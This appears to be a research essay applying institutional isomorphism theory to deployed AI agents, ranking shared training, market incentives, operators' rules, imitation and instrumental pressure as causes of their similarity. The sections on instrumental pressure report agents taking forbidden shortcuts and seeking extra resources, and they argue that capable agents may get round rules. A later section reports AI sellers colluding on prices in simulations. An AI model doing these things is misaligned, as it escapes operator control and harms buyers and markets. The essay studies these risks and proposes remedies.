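Direct contact between agents seems to be uncommon outside teams that one operator sets up. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 supported the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, but only six supported the Agent2Agent protocol.

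Moltbook is the main public exception. It had about 2 million posts and 15 million comments when *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) was written. Its membership is hard to interpret, because *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that security researchers found only about 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million registered agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents were instructed in a file to check the site every 30 minutes, so they don't necessarily visit because being around other agents helps with their goals.

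Agents probably encounter other agents' work much more often than they interact with other agents directly. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found traces of coding agents in about 72% of new software projects, compared with 26% of older ones. Agents also write tools for other agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) found signs of AI help in 62% of the new tool servers published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

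### How agents differ from organizations

| | Organizations | AI agents | Likely effect on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | No two hospitals have the same staff and history | An operator can run thousands of exact copies | Stronger shared training |
| Starting point | Organizations in a young field are often diverse | Agents for a new kind of task may share a model from the first day | Similarity without convergence |
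| Replacement | Closures and takeovers can take years | An operator can switch models quickly | Potentially faster selection |
| Dependence | Managers can bargain or look for other funders | The operator can rewrite the instructions at any time | Stronger coercion |
| Contact | Managers change jobs, meet and read about rivals | Many agents see only traces of others' choices | Weaker imitation |
| Assets | Organizations own cash and buildings | Agents usually use the operator's money and accounts | Weaker instrumental pressure |

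DiMaggio and Powell asked how a diverse field becomes uniform. AI agents may instead start out alike and grow apart as operators give them different instructions and markets reward different choices. A researcher who looked only for convergence over time could therefore miss most of their similarity, because it was there at the start.

Operators also replace models less often than they could. In *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, only 11% of company teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Yet Anthropic's share of companies' spending rose from 24% to 40% between 2024 and 2025. Companies mostly add providers rather than drop them, so selection seems to depend more on which models get new work than on which lose old work.

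### What should dominate, and when

No study has compared all five mechanisms among deployed agents, so this ranking is an inference. The typical agent in these figures shares a model family with many others, works for short periods, keeps little from one task to the next and rarely deals with other agents directly. For such an agent, shared training probably matters most, followed by market incentives and operators' rules, then imitation, and finally instrumental pressure. The order would probably differ for agents working under other conditions.

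Shared training should be the main reason agents behave alike in first responses and short tasks. An agent makes its first choice before that choice has affected any price, before any rival has failed, and often before it can see what others chose, as on the first day of Ezaki and colleagues' freight market. This prediction would be wrong if agents with no contact and no common instructions agreed on first choices no more often than people doing the same work, or if most of the agreement disappeared once each operator wrote its own instructions.

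Over weeks or months, market incentives and operators' rules will probably determine which of these habits last. The freight agents moved away from crowded carriers as prices rose, and an operator that dislikes a habit can forbid it. Habits that don't hurt anyone's business, such as favoring certain names, may last much longer because nobody has a reason to correct them. Shared training would be a stronger influence than this ranking assumes if agents from many companies still had a habit months after it became expensive, even though their operators were free to change it.

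Imitation should grow wherever agents can read one another's choices, as they can on Moltbook, in shared code and in teams. This prediction would be wrong if showing agents a made-up majority, with its choice picked at random, didn't change what they chose in ordinary work, or if agents that couldn't see one another's choices converged just as fast. Watching Moltbook isn't enough to test this prediction, because many of its agents may share a model and so behave alike without imitating one another. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) searched 10,465 agents' introductions for model names and found 1,014 that mentioned Claude and 35 that mentioned GPT, but could not classify 6,696.

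Instrumental pressure should matter more when tasks are long, when agents can keep resources for later and when the permitted way to finish is blocked. An agent that will stop in under a minute has little use for resources it could save for later. The best evidence so far is that agents in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment took far more shortcuts when they couldn't use the official procedure. The prediction would fail if agents with unrelated tasks didn't seek extra credits more often when the tasks were longer and the credits carried over, or if they sought credits just as often when the credits were useless.

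### Why instrumental pressure might overtake the rest

A weak agent may mostly repeat what was familiar in its training, while a more capable one can work out what its situation requires. Two capable agents trained on entirely different text could both discover that saved notes, spare computing time and a working login help with a long job. As agents improve, they should share fewer mistakes, and more of their remaining similarity should come from doing what is useful.

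Deployment is also moving towards the conditions that favour instrumental pressure. According to Stein, tools that let agents change things, rather than just read or analyse them, rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. It also thinks existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them, so agents might work alone for longer even if models don't improve. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic, though none of the work measured is fully autonomous.

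Selection and training could then strengthen the tendency. Operators pay for finished work, so they may keep the agents that are best at securing what they need. Developers that train models on long tasks may unintentionally reward the same habit. Rules might not prevent it, because a capable agent could find ways to get a resource that the rule's writers didn't foresee.

This argument works well for means that operators permit. Designers already give agents memory, logins and payment tools because so many tasks need them. The resulting similarity among agents fits Bostrom's thesis, except that the designers did the reasoning for them.

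The argument is weaker for methods that operators forbid. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tests, and a more capable agent may also be better at recognizing what its operator would object to. Users who approve fewer actions in advance may not exercise less oversight. Experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions one by one but interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. More capable models also may not stop sharing mistakes quickly. Kim and colleagues found that when two accurate models were both wrong, they were especially likely to choose the same wrong answer.

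Testing successive models that one developer had trained to follow the same rules would provide better evidence. The case would be much stronger if each new model sought resources more often than the last across unrelated tasks, but only when the resources were useful.

### Whether agents make their users alike

Similar agents could also make the organizations that use them more alike, a process described in *Artificial intelligence as a mechanism of algorithmic isomorphism* (Endacott and Leonardi, 2024). In DiMaggio and Powell's account, organizations become alike because people inside them respond to outside pressure. In algorithmic isomorphism, an AI tool that has learned from many organizations makes decisions inside each of them and favours what suits the average user. Managers may not realize that they have adopted other organizations' ways of working.

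The accepted manuscript, *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, gives the extended example of an AI agent that scheduled meetings. The study draws on interviews with five of the agent's developers and 15 users, and on second interviews with 13 of the users six to nine months later. The agent had learned from all its customers' data, and a large share of those customers were salespeople. Users in other jobs found their calendars filling up with meetings until their weeks resembled a salesperson's.

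The interviews illustrate the idea but don't test it, because Endacott and Leonardi did not measure calendars or compare these users with people who scheduled their own meetings. The pooled data may not have been the main cause, since the developers wanted the agent to arrange as many meetings as possible, and an agent with that aim could crowd a calendar even if it had learned from only one person. Endacott and Leonardi also acknowledge that they may be describing only the spread of a practice, not the deeper institutional change that DiMaggio and Powell meant.

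In *Algorithmic isomorphism*, another theoretical paper, Galang, Nylund and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that deep learning algorithms, not people, will determine what form organizations take. They also expect data to become the main source of competitive advantage, which could make organizations less alike, since companies with different data might have good reason to act differently.

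Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) write about language in *Technohybridism*, but their approach is also useful for testing such claims. They distinguish between the production, selection, uptake and persistence of AI wording, and ask how much would have changed without AI. They cite an estimate that AI assisted up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases by late 2024. That shows considerable uptake, but not that the companies kept the wording or changed how they worked.

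If shared training matters most in short tasks, algorithmic isomorphism should appear first in routine documents and small decisions. It should be weakest where an organization gives its agents its own detailed instructions or gains customers by being different.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Main cause of similarity | Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training | Use varied models, or tell agents to choose at random among good options | Rival companies' models still have much in common |
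| Selection and other market incentives | Change what the market rewards | Individual operators rarely control the rules |
| Coercion | Narrow the rule, or allow several ways to comply | The rule may protect people less well |
| Imitation | Hide others' choices until each agent has decided | Agents lose useful information |
| Instrumental pressure | Limit what agents can keep or acquire | Long tasks may need those resources |

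A remedy for the wrong cause may do nothing. If agents hoard credits because a platform gives priority to large balances, replacing half of the agents with another company's model probably won't stop the hoarding.

Using different models can reduce collusion among AI agents, but a little variety may not be enough. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) simulated markets in which four AI sellers set prices, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive than the average market of identical sellers. Some models also colluded much more readily than others, so the choice of models matters as well as the number.

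Market rules can spread agents' requests more widely even if their preferences stay the same. In the final week of Ezaki and colleagues' simulation, the three most popular carriers received 46% of shippers' first choices but only 39% of all requests, because full carriers turned some loads away and the shippers tried other carriers.

Limiting an agent's resources can backfire, because an agent whose budget is too small for its task cannot finish in the permitted way and may take shortcuts instead. Operators should therefore give agents enough for the task and let them finish by reporting a shortage. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' follow-up, the option to report a shortage made shortcuts much rarer.
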